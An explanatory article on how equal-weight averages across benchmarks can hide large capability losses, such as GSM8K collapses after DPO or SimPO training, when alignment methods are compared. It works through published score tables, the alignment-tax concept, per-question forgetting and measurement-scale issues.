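# How averaging across benchmarks hides capability collapse when alignment methods are compared

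## Alignment methods, benchmarks and what an average leaves out

An alignment method changes a trained language model so that it behaves as people want, for instance by following instructions or refusing to help with serious harm. Most methods do this through further training, but some leave the model's weights alone and alter its internal activity while it runs. Either kind of change can make the model worse at things it could do before, so researchers who compare methods also test abilities such as mathematics and coding. They usually average those ability scores to keep the comparison readable. The average can hold steady, or even rise, while the score for one ability falls by a third. A capability collapse is a fall that is too large to be noise and large enough to make the model unfit for the task.

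### The methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest alignment method. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like them.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labellers rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning then trains the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method, starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors provided the demonstrations and rankings.

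Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains a model on pairs of answers without a reward model or reinforcement learning. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as a reference. Many variants soon followed, including *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which removes the frozen copy and scores each answer by its average likelihood per token (a token is the word-piece a model reads and writes), so that length alone does not decide which answer wins.

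### How a comparison is built

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, usually as the percentage correct. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, GSM8K has school mathematics word problems, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. IFEval gives instructions and uses a program to check whether the model followed them. A score can be weak evidence of the ability it is meant to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, lists the usual reasons, including test questions that leaked into the training data and results that shift with the wording of the prompt.

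The SimPO experiments are a typical comparison of alignment methods. Meng and colleagues started with a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which serves as the baseline for later changes, and trained it further with each of nine preference methods, including DPO and SimPO. They aimed to improve chat quality, which they measured by having GPT-4 Turbo compare the trained model's answers with those of a fixed rival on two tests, one with 805 questions and the other with 500. For a Mistral model with seven billion parameters, the win rate on the 805-question test, corrected for answer length, rose from 8.4% for the starting model to 15.1% with DPO and 21.5% with SimPO. They reported the ability benchmarks in an appendix.

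That division of labour is somewhat suspect, because gaps between methods on the target can shrink when the comparison is more tightly controlled. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) used the same training stages for DPO, SimPO and several related methods, and tuned each one carefully. Many of the advantages reported in earlier papers disappeared, and every method did about as well as DPO or worse. If methods tie on chat quality, the choice between them depends largely on how much each one reduces the model's other abilities.

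Studies usually report the capability a model loses during alignment as a change in its average benchmark score. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this convention. It defines general capability as the unweighted mean of a model's benchmark scores, and the damage from alignment as the mean before alignment minus the mean after.

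### Dilution and cancellation

Take *n* tasks with equal weight. The change on a task is the score after the method minus the starting model's score, in percentage points; call the changes Δ₁ to Δₙ. The mean then changes by

(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / *n*.

If the score on one of *n* tasks falls by *d* points and the others don't change, the equal-weight mean falls by *d*/*n*. A fall of 40 points in one of MMLU's 57 subjects therefore lowers the mean across subjects by 40/57, or about 0.7 points. If MMLU is one of five equally weighted benchmarks in a suite, the suite's mean falls by about 0.14 points. With unequal weights that sum to 1, the mean falls by the task's weight times *d*. So if every question counts equally, the same fall in a subject with fewer questions than average lowers the mean even less.

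This affects rules that people use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to stop reinforcement learning when the loss of ability passes an acceptable threshold, typically a fall of 2–5% on MMLU. If these are percentage points, two subjects could fall by 40 points each without triggering the 2-point limit, because the mean would fall by only 1.4 points. Under the 5-point limit, seven subjects could fall that far, lowering the mean by 4.9 points.

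With dilution, the mean still falls slightly when one task's score drops, but gains on other tasks can cancel that fall entirely. A gain of *d* on one task offsets a drop of *d* on another, and so do smaller gains spread across several tasks that add up to *d*. In a suite of *n* tasks, if *n* − 1 tasks each rise by *g* and the remaining task falls by (*n* − 1)*g*, the mean does not change. In a suite of ten, gains of 4 points on nine tasks offset a 36-point fall on the tenth.

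Both effects appear together in published results. Kim and colleagues trained small open models with DPO on different selections of preference data, each 5% of the full set. Their scores for one selection rule, NICE, applied to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, are as follows.

| Benchmark | Starting model | After DPO on the NICE selection | Change | Change ÷ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.49 | 73.86 | +0.37 | +0.07 |
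| IFEval | 76.37 | 72.85 | −3.52 | −0.70 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 89.51 | 89.42 | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| HumanEval | 84.15 | 79.27 | −4.88 | −0.98 |
| GSM8K | 84.08 | 87.49 | +3.41 | +0.68 |
| Mean | 81.52 | 80.58 | −0.94 | |

The last column shows how much each benchmark contributes to the change in the mean. Programming fell by nearly 5 points, but averaging reduces its effect on the mean to about 1 point. Instruction following fell by 3.5 points, and the gain in mathematics offsets almost all of that loss's effect on the mean. The mean falls by only 0.94 points, which most readers would overlook.

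It also affects the ranking. By the mean, NICE comes third among the twelve training sets in that comparison. It beats TSDS, another selection rule, whose mean fell by 1.10. But TSDS cost the model only 0.61 points of programming and 0.68 of mathematics, and its largest loss, 3.82 on IFEval, is smaller than the 4.88 that NICE lost on HumanEval. Anyone who wanted the model for code would have the order the other way round. (A few points on a short programming test may be partly luck, so this is an illustration of the arithmetic and hardly a verdict on NICE.)

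In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a case that luck does not explain. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for safety in several ways and scored each version on ten benchmarks. One version used SFT and then DPO, both through LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. Eight of its ten scores fell. Its score on IFEval, which measures instruction following, fell by three quarters, from 67.28 to 16.82, and its MMLU score fell by almost 10 points. The summary column, "Avg. Gain", still lists this version at +15.58.

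The plain mean of the ten changes is −2.98, so the published average must be calculated differently. Expressing each change as a percentage of the starting score and then averaging the ten percentages gives exactly the published figure. One safety test, WildChat, rose from 15.80 to 80.80, a gain of 411% on a low starting score, which alone adds 41 percentage points to the average and outweighs all eight losses. The same column puts this version above one that Sun and colleagues made by blending the weights of the trained and untrained models. The blended model has an average gain of 11.72 and an IFEval score of 62.11. Sun and colleagues print every score and warn readers against drawing conclusions from the aggregate alone, but that warning is easily lost when someone copies the last column into a slide.

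### When a gain may pay for a loss

An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns many task scores into one number or ranking. A rule is compensatory if a gain on one task can cancel a loss on another. The plain mean, weighted means and the average of percentages just described are all compensatory.

A mean lets gains on one benchmark offset losses on another, which is reasonable for some questions, such as which model is stronger overall. Suppose a company wants one general assistant and knows roughly how its users' requests divide among the tested tasks. If it weights each task by its share of the requests, the weighted mean estimates what fraction of requests the model will get right. For someone who only counts correct answers, five more in mathematics make up for five fewer in programming. Averaging also reduces chance errors, so when several benchmarks test much the same skill, their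 mean is a steadier measure of it than any one of them.

Whether a method broke anything is a different kind of question, and the answer is yes if the score on any one task has fallen too far, regardless of the other scores. A tutoring firm that needs arithmetic gets nothing from better reading comprehension. Much of the dispute over averages is about whether the people who lose are the same people who gain. Equal weights make that hard to check because they seldom match anyone's actual use. Programming counts for a fifth in the table above because the suite has five benchmarks.

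A rule that tolerated no losses would reject nearly every method, because if enough tasks are tested, the score on at least one will fall, if only by chance. That is a reason to decide beforehand how large a fall is acceptable on each task, but it doesn't justify letting gains on some tasks offset losses on others. Ulurmak and Kurban come to a similar view on a larger scale. They want reports to treat capability, robustness of behaviour and openness about governance as separate layers of evidence rather than combine them into a single safety score.

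### The "alignment tax"

Researchers call the ability a model loses through alignment training the alignment tax, or the safety tax when the training is for safety. Over five years, they have increasingly used the term to describe averages rather than lists of particular losses.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) made early use of the term "alignment tax" and examined the concern that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones. It tested a mild intervention, a long prompt made of fourteen conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. On two Python tests, the prompt made small models worse but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, it made models of every size slightly worse. The paper reports each test separately, under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses".

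A few months later, Ouyang and colleagues also reported each loss separately. RLHF had made their model worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension (the SQuAD and DROP datasets), at choosing sensible endings for passages (HellaSwag) and at translating French into English. Mixing some of the original training objective back in reduced the losses on all of these datasets, and the model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on the others. Ouyang and colleagues also argued that a technique that causes large losses may not be adopted, which leaves developers with an incentive to use unaligned models.

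*Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023) inferred an alignment tax from a fall in average performance over a set of language tasks. Judging overall performance this way can understate a large loss on one benchmark. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), stronger alignment lowered Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score by a fifth, from 82.22 to 65.50, but the paper describes reasoning ability as decreasing slightly. The mean over all four benchmarks fell by only 3.9 points, partly because the score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, rose by 4.68.

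In 2026 the term covers all of these usages and some new ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a "minimal safety tax" based on an average fall of 2 to 4 points over seven benchmarks. A mean fall of 4 points over seven benchmarks could be 4 points on each or 28 on one, but the paper also gives the separate scores and notes that MMLU and IFEval held roughly steady while scores on a test of physical common sense sometimes fell. Sun and colleagues define the tax as the fall in a metric over a whole evaluation suite, and Kim and colleagues define it as the fall in a mean. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses the same name for less varied output and poorer calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy), and *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) extends it to cases where training a model towards one value shifts its behaviour on others. Yuan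 (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, keeps the older, itemised usage, reporting changes of −0.55, −3.52 and −30 points on three tasks after a single kind of training and assessing each task separately.

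## Tabulating each method's change from its starting model

Yuan listed a separate change for every task for one kind of training, and a reader can do the same for most published comparisons. Papers usually print a table of scores with one row per method, one column per benchmark, and the mean at the end. If one row belongs to the starting model, the reader can subtract it from all the others. This takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet and makes the worst drop in each row easy to see.

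### Which row to subtract

The starting model is the model as it was just before the alignment method was applied, and a paper with several training stages may offer more than one candidate. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), choosing the wrong one would be badly misleading. The Gemma model was trained in two stages, continued pretraining on plain text and then a preference stage. Before either stage, it scored 29.0% on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%, because the test didn't use the chat format the model had been trained on. Continued pretraining raised the score to 52.8%.

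Subtracting the original model's score gives a gain of nearly 24 points, mostly due to the mismatch between model and test. The preference method's own effect is the change from the model just before the preference stage. Measured that way, the average over six benchmarks fell by 2.1 points for Gemma and rose by 0.2 for a Qwen model.

### The SimPO scores as changes

The 2024 SimPO experiments make a good worked example because Meng and colleagues reported all their ability scores, including those of the starting models. The models have long been superseded, but the same arithmetic applies to any newer table.

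Meng and colleagues used four settings. In the two "Base" settings, they applied supervised fine-tuning on public conversations to a pretrained model (Mistral 7B or Llama-3 8B), then trained the result on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. In the two "Instruct" settings, they started with the developer's own chat model, which generated five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. A small ranking model picked the best and worst answers as the preference pair. In every setting, the row labelled SFT is the starting model. The changes in the Instruct settings cover only the last step of a longer training process, which the chat models' developers have not fully described.

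Five of the nine preference methods (DPO, R-DPO, KTO, IPO and SimPO) train only on which answers people preferred. R-DPO is DPO with a penalty on length, KTO learns from answers individually labelled good or bad, and IPO drops one of DPO's assumptions about how preferences relate to rewards. The other four (RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO) add a supervised term that keeps raising the likelihood of the preferred answer, as ordinary fine-tuning would. The table below lists the changes for Llama-3-Base in percentage points, with the starting scores in the top row.

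| Method | Supervised term | MMLU | ARC | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | Winograd | GSM8K | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Starting score* | | 64.88 | 60.15 | 81.37 | 45.33 | 75.77 | 46.32 | 62.30 |
| DPO | no | −0.57 | +4.27 | +2.50 | +8.15 | +0.55 | −7.65 | +1.21 |
| R-DPO | no | −0.69 | +4.44 | +2.53 | +8.08 | +0.16 | −7.05 | +1.25 |
| KTO | no | −0.46 | +2.99 | +2.18 | +10.43 | +0.32 | −7.35 | +1.35 |
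| IPO | no | −0.48 | +2.73 | −0.91 | +8.87 | −3.55 | −23.65 | −2.83 |
| SimPO | no | −0.88 | +5.04 | +1.72 | +14.13 | +1.42 | −14.78 | +1.11 |
| RRHF | yes | −0.17 | +1.97 | +0.66 | +9.68 | +1.74 | −2.04 | +1.97 |
| SLiC-HF | yes | −0.52 | +1.28 | +0.51 | +9.62 | +1.50 | +2.50 | +2.48 |
| CPO | yes | +0.10 | +1.54 | +0.66 | +8.96 | +0.39 | +0.61 | +2.04 |
| ORPO | yes | −0.44 | +1.54 | +0.87 | +10.78 | +1.74 | +3.72 | +3.04 |

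With SimPO, the mean rose from 62.30 to 63.41 even though the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by almost a third, from 46.32 to 31.54. A rise on TruthfulQA from 45.33 to 59.46 offset nearly all of that loss. Together, these two changes lowered the sum of the six scores by 0.65 points, while the other four benchmarks raised it by 7.30. The net gain of 6.65 points, divided by six, gives the 1.11-point rise in the mean.

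Eight of the nine methods beat the starting model on the mean, and five of those eight had lost mathematics. The exception, IPO, halved the GSM8K score, and even that shows up in the mean as a fall of less than 3 points. (Medians and minimums treat these rows quite differently, as a later section works out.)

TruthfulQA rose by at least 8 points under every method, which raised every mean. Without TruthfulQA, four of the eight methods that beat the starting model (DPO, R-DPO, KTO and SimPO) fall below it. Meng and colleagues suggest that the preference data happened to contain examples that stress truthfulness. If they are right, much of the gain that offset the losses in mathematics came from the choice of training set. MMLU changed by less than a point under every method, while changes in GSM8K ranged from −23.65 to +3.72, so the methods differ mostly in mathematics.

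Even when the mean falls, it can understate the damage. In the Llama-3-Instruct setting, DPO lowered the mean by 1.03 points, from 66.89 to 65.86, which many readers would put down to noise, but it lowered the GSM8K score by 18.88 points, from 68.69 to 49.81. R-DPO lowered the GSM8K score by 24.79 points and the mean by only 1.71.

The four settings include 36 combinations of method and model. The mean rose in 24 of them, but the GSM8K score fell in 17 of those 24. Some of these drops are too small to count as collapses; with DPO on Mistral-Instruct, for example, the score fell by only 0.16 points. The largest relative drop in GSM8K came from RRHF on Mistral-Base, where the score fell from 28.13 to 4.78 and the mean fell by 4.86.

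### Why the mathematics score fell

Meng and colleagues noticed the drop and offered several possible causes: the preference data, the training settings, a mismatch between the chat format used in training and the format used in the tests, and the training objective. They tested some of these in revisions of their paper.

The argument about the objective is that training can widen the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected answers without making the preferred one more likely. In mathematics, the two answers may differ by a single token, as in "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5", and training on such pairs may teach the model little about which token is right. A supervised term should help because it directly raises the likelihood of the preferred answer.

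The table above fits this account well. The four methods with a supervised term changed GSM8K scores by between −2.04 and +3.72 points, while the five without one lost between 7 and 24 points. The split is equally clear in the Llama-3-Instruct setting, where methods with the term lost 1 to 4 points and those without it lost 10 to 25. The Mistral-Base results do not fit the pattern, since RRHF collapsed despite having the term and KTO gained 10.38 points without it.

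Meng and colleagues also ran a more direct test, adding a supervised term to SimPO on Llama-3-Instruct. This reduced the drop in GSM8K score from 13.04 to 4.63 points but lowered the length-corrected chat win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

Complaints from users that the released Llama-3 SimPO models had become worse at specific skills prompted a check of the training settings. At the released model's learning rate, GSM8K fell from 78.5 to 57.4, while the win rate rose from 26.0% to 53.7%. At half that rate, GSM8K fell only to 77.0 and the win rate still reached 44.6%, so about two thirds of the chat gain came with a loss of only 1.5 points in GSM8K. The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, though. SimPO's run on Llama-3-Base used a rate only slightly above the lower one and still lost 14.78 points. On Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, SimPO left math scores roughly unchanged at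 every learning rate tested.

Better preference data gave mixed results. With a stronger reward model ranking the answers, KTO's drop on Llama-3-Instruct shrank from 11.68 to 2.28 points, but RRHF's grew from 2.58 to 10.01. SimPO's drop shrank from 17.97 to 13.04, and its mean moved from 1.64 points below the starting model to 0.84 above it. Meng and colleagues also changed two other SimPO settings, so the data alone may not explain the improvement. A reader who looked only at the mean would have concluded that the new version had fixed the problem, although a 13-point drop remained.

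The chat-format explanation remains untested because none of these experiments changed only the format. The explanation from single-token differences has only indirect support. Adding a supervised term helped, but such a term also keeps the model closer to ordinary text, which could preserve its mathematical ability for unrelated reasons.

### Later measurements of the same methods

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced FocalPO, a variant of DPO that gives less weight to preference pairs the model ranks wrongly, and tested it on the same six abilities. On a Mistral model, FocalPO raised the printed average from 59.9 to 62.7, while the GSM8K score fell from 38.8 to 33.0. On Llama-3-Instruct, the printed average rose from 68.3 to 69.9, while the GSM8K score fell from 75.7 to 72.6. The printed averages don't match the columns beside them (the six Llama-3-Instruct starting scores average 64.3),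 but the means of the six scores also rose, by 3.0 points on Mistral and 1.5 on Llama-3-Instruct. The average column of any table is worth recomputing before relying on it.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge the mathematics loss and argue that general benchmarks are not especially relevant, since alignment aims at helpfulness and truthfulness. That is a fair defence of the method's purpose, but it is hard to reconcile with presenting the rise in the average as an improvement.

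They also scored the released SimPO version of Llama-3-Instruct, for which Meng and colleagues had published two different GSM8K results. The three measurements of SimPO's effect on this model are losses of 5.0, 13.0 and 21.1 points, so the largest is about four times the smallest.

In October 2026, Qu, Han and colleagues retrained the methods in *LSC-DPO*. They followed the SimPO recipe for Llama-3 8B, using the same supervised fine-tuning conversations and preference data, and found no drop for SimPO. The GSM8K results for SimPO are now as follows:

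| Measured by | Model that SimPO trained | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Llama-3-Base | 46.32 | 31.54 | −14.78 |
| Qu and colleagues | Llama-3-Base, retrained | 49.20 | 52.54 | +3.34 |
| Qu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 82.18 | 84.84 | +2.66 |
| Meng and colleagues, worked examples in the prompt | Llama-3-Instruct, released version | 68.69 | 55.65 | −13.04 |
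| Meng and colleagues, no worked examples | Llama-3-Instruct, released version | 78.5 | 57.4 | −21.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-Instruct, released version | 75.7 | 70.7 | −5.0 |
| Meng and colleagues, no worked examples | Gemma 2, released version | 87.4 | 88.0 | +0.6 |

Eight preference methods appear in both Llama-3-Base comparisons, and for seven of them, including SimPO, the GSM8K change has the opposite sign in 2026. IPO went from a loss of 23.65 points to a gain of 5.16, and ORPO from a gain of 3.72 to a loss of 4.85. Only R-DPO lost points both times. This is evidence against the idea that a supervised term protects mathematics, because in the retrained set the three methods that have one (SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO) all lost points, while DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO gained. On Qwen3-8B, ORPO lowered the mathematics score by 14.70 points and the mean by under 3.

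The reason for the difference is unclear. Qu and colleagues used one learning rate for every method, whereas Meng and colleagues tuned each method separately, and each group trained its own starting model. But Qu and colleagues also ran the released SimPO checkpoints through their own tests and report "highly similar results". If that means the released Llama-3-Base model showed no drop either, then the 2024 drop came from how the test was run, not from the training. They print no scores for those checkpoints, so readers can't confirm this. A later section covers faults in prompts and scorers.

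The gain in chat performance, which the training targeted, also disappeared when it was remeasured. On a test of 500 hard chat prompts, Meng and colleagues measured a rise in win rate from 3.3% to 23.4% for SimPO on Llama-3-Base. OpenAI has since retired the judge model they used. With a newer judge, Qu and colleagues got 26.4% for the starting model and 20.1% for SimPO, and every other released preference model also scored below the starting model. A table of changes should therefore include a column for the training target and name the judge and test settings next to each column.

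The evidence shows that preference training damages mathematics performance for particular models, training runs and tests, but not that it does so in general. Whichever set of scores is right, an average can hide this damage, so readers have to look at the mathematics column to see whether it occurred.

### Flips inside a single benchmark

A benchmark score is itself an average over questions, so it can hide losses too. If a model gets 65 of 100 questions right before training and 64 after, it may have lost one correct answer, or lost 20 and gained 19.

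*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) separately counts the questions that go from right to wrong (forgetting) and those that go from wrong to right, which it calls "backward transfer". If *F* and *B* are the shares of questions in these two groups, the score changes by *B* − *F*, so the same before and after scores can come from many values of *F*.

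The SimPO scores show how wide the range can be. On Llama-3-Base, MMLU fell by 0.88 points, and Meng and colleagues concluded that preference training largely retains knowledge. The starting model got 35.12% of the questions wrong, so at most that share could go from wrong to right. This puts *F* between 0.88% and 36.00%, and the published scores aren't enough to narrow the range. For GSM8K, the range is 14.78% to 46.32%. Anyone who has saved the answers to individual questions can replace these ranges with a count.

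Whether the count matters depends on the benchmark. Harmon and colleagues argue that knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another, which seems right for factual questions. School math problems are closer to interchangeable samples of one skill, so a model that starts failing one train-speed problem and starts solving another has probably not lost anything a user would notice.

Multiple-choice tests bring a further complication, because some flips are lucky guesses that went the other way. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many from the two scores alone. They assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among *k* options. A guess is wrong *k* − 1 times for every time it is right, so if *a* is the share of correct answers, the share that are lucky guesses is (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1). The expected share of right-to-wrong flips due to chance is the lucky share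 before training times the share of wrong answers after it:

*F*(chance) = (1 − *a*(before))/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *a*(after)).

Chance-adjusted forgetting is *F* minus this amount, or zero if the result is negative. The correction for wrong-to-right flips is the same size, so adjusting both does not affect the change in score unless a negative result is replaced with zero.

The paper's worked example contains an error. Accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on a test with four options, and raw forgetting is 10%. The share of lucky correct answers before training is 0.20/3, or about 6.7%, and multiplying it by the 30% of wrong answers after training gives 2%. By the paper's formula, adjusted forgetting is therefore 8%, not the printed figure of about 6%. The paper also suggests comparing adjusted forgetting with the most a model could forget, which is the share of questions it answered correctly without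 luck. Here that maximum is 80% minus 6.7%, or 73.3%, so the model forgot roughly a ninth of what it could have forgotten.

The correction probably removes too little. Suppose a model scores 80% both before and after training and knows the same answers both times. Before training, it guesses correctly on 6.7% of the questions. If it guesses afresh after training, it gets three quarters of those wrong, so 5% of all questions flip from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only 1.3%, because it multiplies the 6.7% by the 20% error rate on the whole test instead of the 75% error rate on guessed questions. The remaining 3.7% would count as forgetting, even though the model forgot nothing. Real models often repeat their guesses, which reduces the error, but the corrected figure still tends to overstate forgetting.

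That makes it more striking that Harmon and colleagues mostly found modest forgetting. They compared nearly 30 models with the models they were trained from, on 12 public benchmarks divided into close to 100 subdomains. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting and moderate gains, which were largest in mathematics. Training base models to reason step by step caused about as much forgetting and larger gains. When models that already followed instructions were given reasoning training, small datasets changed little in either direction, and results with large datasets varied too much for any single factor to explain. Larger models usually forgot less. Harmon and colleagues had expected heavier losses, based on earlier work on training models on one task after another.

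The exceptions were limited to particular categories. Forgetting after instruction tuning was highest in the categories labeled Culture and Knowledge, but both are narrower than their names suggest. Culture, for example, consists of only two tasks, sports understanding and film recommendation. None of the training types studied isolates a preference method such as DPO or SimPO, so the modest totals don't contradict the large drops in the SimPO table.

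Harmon and colleagues also compared their count with the usual measure, the fall in the score, for a Qwen2.5 model further trained on code. The flips suggested a moderate amount of forgetting, while the score suggested little. Part of that gap is guaranteed because raw *F* equals the fall in the score plus *B*, so it can never be smaller than the fall. A high *F* is a reason to look at which questions flipped, but it doesn't by itself establish that training damaged anything. Tests for telling real flips from noise come later.

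Checking individual questions can change the conclusion about how much a model has forgotten. In the models trained most heavily on code, Harmon and colleagues found some answers written inside Python programs, and others where the options were numbers and the model gave the number instead of the option's letter. The scorer marked these wrong, so some of the questions counted as forgotten were ones the model could still answer.

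## Putting scores from different tasks on a common scale

The "Mean" column in the table of SimPO changes gives a point on MMLU the same weight as a point on GSM8K. Measurement theory provides a test of whether such an average is meaningful, and researchers can rescale scores in several ways before averaging them. Rescaling fixes some problems, but none of the simple methods makes SimPO's loss in mathematics show up in the mean, and one moves SimPO to the top of the table.

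### What a scale allows

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by their permissible transformations, which are changes to the numbers that don't alter what they represent. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies this classification to AI, and the last column below gives Perrier's examples.

| Scale | Permissible transformations | Everyday example | Example in AI |
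|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | Hardness of minerals | Rank on a leaderboard |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, add any constant | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | Estimated ability, with an arbitrary zero |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Length | Training time |

A statement about measurements is meaningful if it stays true, or stays false, under every permissible transformation. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025) illustrate this with temperature in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*. In Fahrenheit, 80 degrees is twice 40 degrees, but in Celsius the same temperatures are 26.67 and 4.44, so whether one is "twice as hot" as the other depends on the scale. A meaningful statement can still be false. The claim that someone weighs a thousand times what they did last year is false in both kilograms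 and pounds.

By this test, comparing two means is meaningful when all the numbers lie on one interval or ratio scale, but not when the scale is ordinal, where medians are the safe comparison. The test is stricter when a benchmark suite has several scales, as it usually does, because each scale can change independently of the others.

Suppose method A gets 70% on a mathematics test and a rating of 6 out of 10 for chat quality, while method B gets 66% and a rating of 8. The means are 38 for A and 37 for B, so A ranks first. If the ratings are multiplied by ten to put them on a 100-point scale, the means become 65 and 73, and B ranks first even though the chats are the same.

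The algebra is short. If someone rescales task *i* by multiplying its scores by αᵢ and adding βᵢ, the change in the mean becomes

(α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂ + … + αₙΔₙ) / *n*.

The added constants cancel because they appear in both the before and after scores. The multipliers remain and act as weights, so choosing a unit for each task also determines how much that task counts, whether or not anyone intended it.

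Percentages give every benchmark the same nominal range, from 0 to 100, but a point on one benchmark may not be worth the same as a point on another. Whether it is depends on what the percentages are supposed to measure.

### Accuracy as a count and as a measure of ability

Accuracy is a very sound measure of how many answers a model got right. Stevens classed counting as a ratio scale, and a model with 80 right answers out of 100 has twice as many as a model with 40.

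Most people who read a benchmark table want to know about ability, though, and accuracy is harder to defend as a scale for that. *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, a note on the Rasch measurement site, argues that right answers differ in size because some questions are harder than others, and concludes that a count of them is at most ordinal. Even if all the questions were equally hard, equal gains in accuracy may not be equal gains in ability. Test designers often assume that the chance of a right answer follows an S-shaped logistic curve. On that curve, going from 50% to 60% takes 0.41 units of ability and going from 85% to 95% takes 1.21, about three times as much. A different curve would give a different ratio, and we can't tell from the scores alone which curve is right.

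Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021) argued that measures of search-engine quality should be mapped onto evenly spaced scales before researchers average them. *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022) replied that most existing measures are well founded and measure what their designers intended. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using Stevens' categories to choose statistics at all. Stevens himself thought that means of ordinal data often led to fruitful results, and that they are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

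Much of the dispute over comparing alignment methods goes away once the claim is stated exactly. A table of accuracies can show that one model answered more of these questions correctly than another, but not that it is more capable. That conclusion also requires that a point of accuracy represent the same difference in capability anywhere on a task's scale, and a way to weigh a gain on one task against a loss on another, neither of which the table provides.

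### Subtracting chance

The best-known way to put scores on a common scale is to correct for guessing. *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand industrial machines, mixes several answer formats, so the same score can mean different things. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance where guessing gets half the marks, but it is well above chance on a question with four options.

If *a* is accuracy and *b* is the chance level, both as fractions, the corrected score is

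(*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

The correction sets chance accuracy to 0 and keeps a perfect score at 1. It makes the same assumption that Harmon and colleagues used to adjust for lucky flips, which is that a model either can answer a question or guesses at random. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest with chance accuracy *b*, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)*b*, and solving for *k* gives the corrected score. FactoryBench allows negative scores, so doing worse than random guessing on a task lowers a model's average.

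*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) sets the chance level at the accuracy of the best constant answer. If 60% of the answers in a yes-or-no test are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" scores 60%, so the right baseline is 60% rather than 50%. The assumption that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random is also crude. A model that can rule out two of four options and then guesses will be right half the time, but the formula treats it as knowing a third of the answers outright.

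Take the Llama-3-Base scores from the SimPO experiment, with chance at 25% for MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag and at 50% for Winograd, and the other two left as they are. (GSM8K asks for a number, so guessing gets almost nothing. TruthfulQA questions have varying numbers of options, so it has no single chance level.)

| Benchmark | Starting model, corrected | SimPO, corrected | Change | Raw change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
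| MMLU | 53.17 | 52.00 | −1.17 | −0.88 |
| ARC | 46.87 | 53.59 | +6.72 | +5.04 |
| HellaSwag | 75.16 | 77.45 | +2.29 | +1.72 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.33 | 59.46 | +14.13 | +14.13 |
| Winograd | 51.54 | 54.38 | +2.84 | +1.42 |
| GSM8K | 46.32 | 31.54 | −14.78 | −14.78 |
| Mean | 53.07 | 54.74 | +1.67 | +1.11 |

Correcting for chance multiplies score changes by 4/3 on four-option tests and by 2 on Winograd, but leaves those on GSM8K unchanged. The weight of mathematics in the mean therefore drops from a sixth to an eighth. With the correction, SimPO's lead over its starting model grows by half. Chance correction is sensible, but here it makes the collapse harder to see.

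### Dividing by headroom or by spread

Another method divides each gain by the headroom, the distance from the starting score to 100. A rise from 90 to 95 then counts as half of the possible gain, the same as a rise from 50 to 75. Chance correction does not change this ratio, because it multiplies the gain and the headroom by the same factor.

Dividing a score change by headroom, the gap between the starting score and 100%, works better for gains than for losses. A model that starts at 98% has two points of headroom, so losing one point counts as a 50% fall. The true ceiling may also be below 100%, because benchmarks contain questions with wrong answer keys, and the formula then overstates the headroom.

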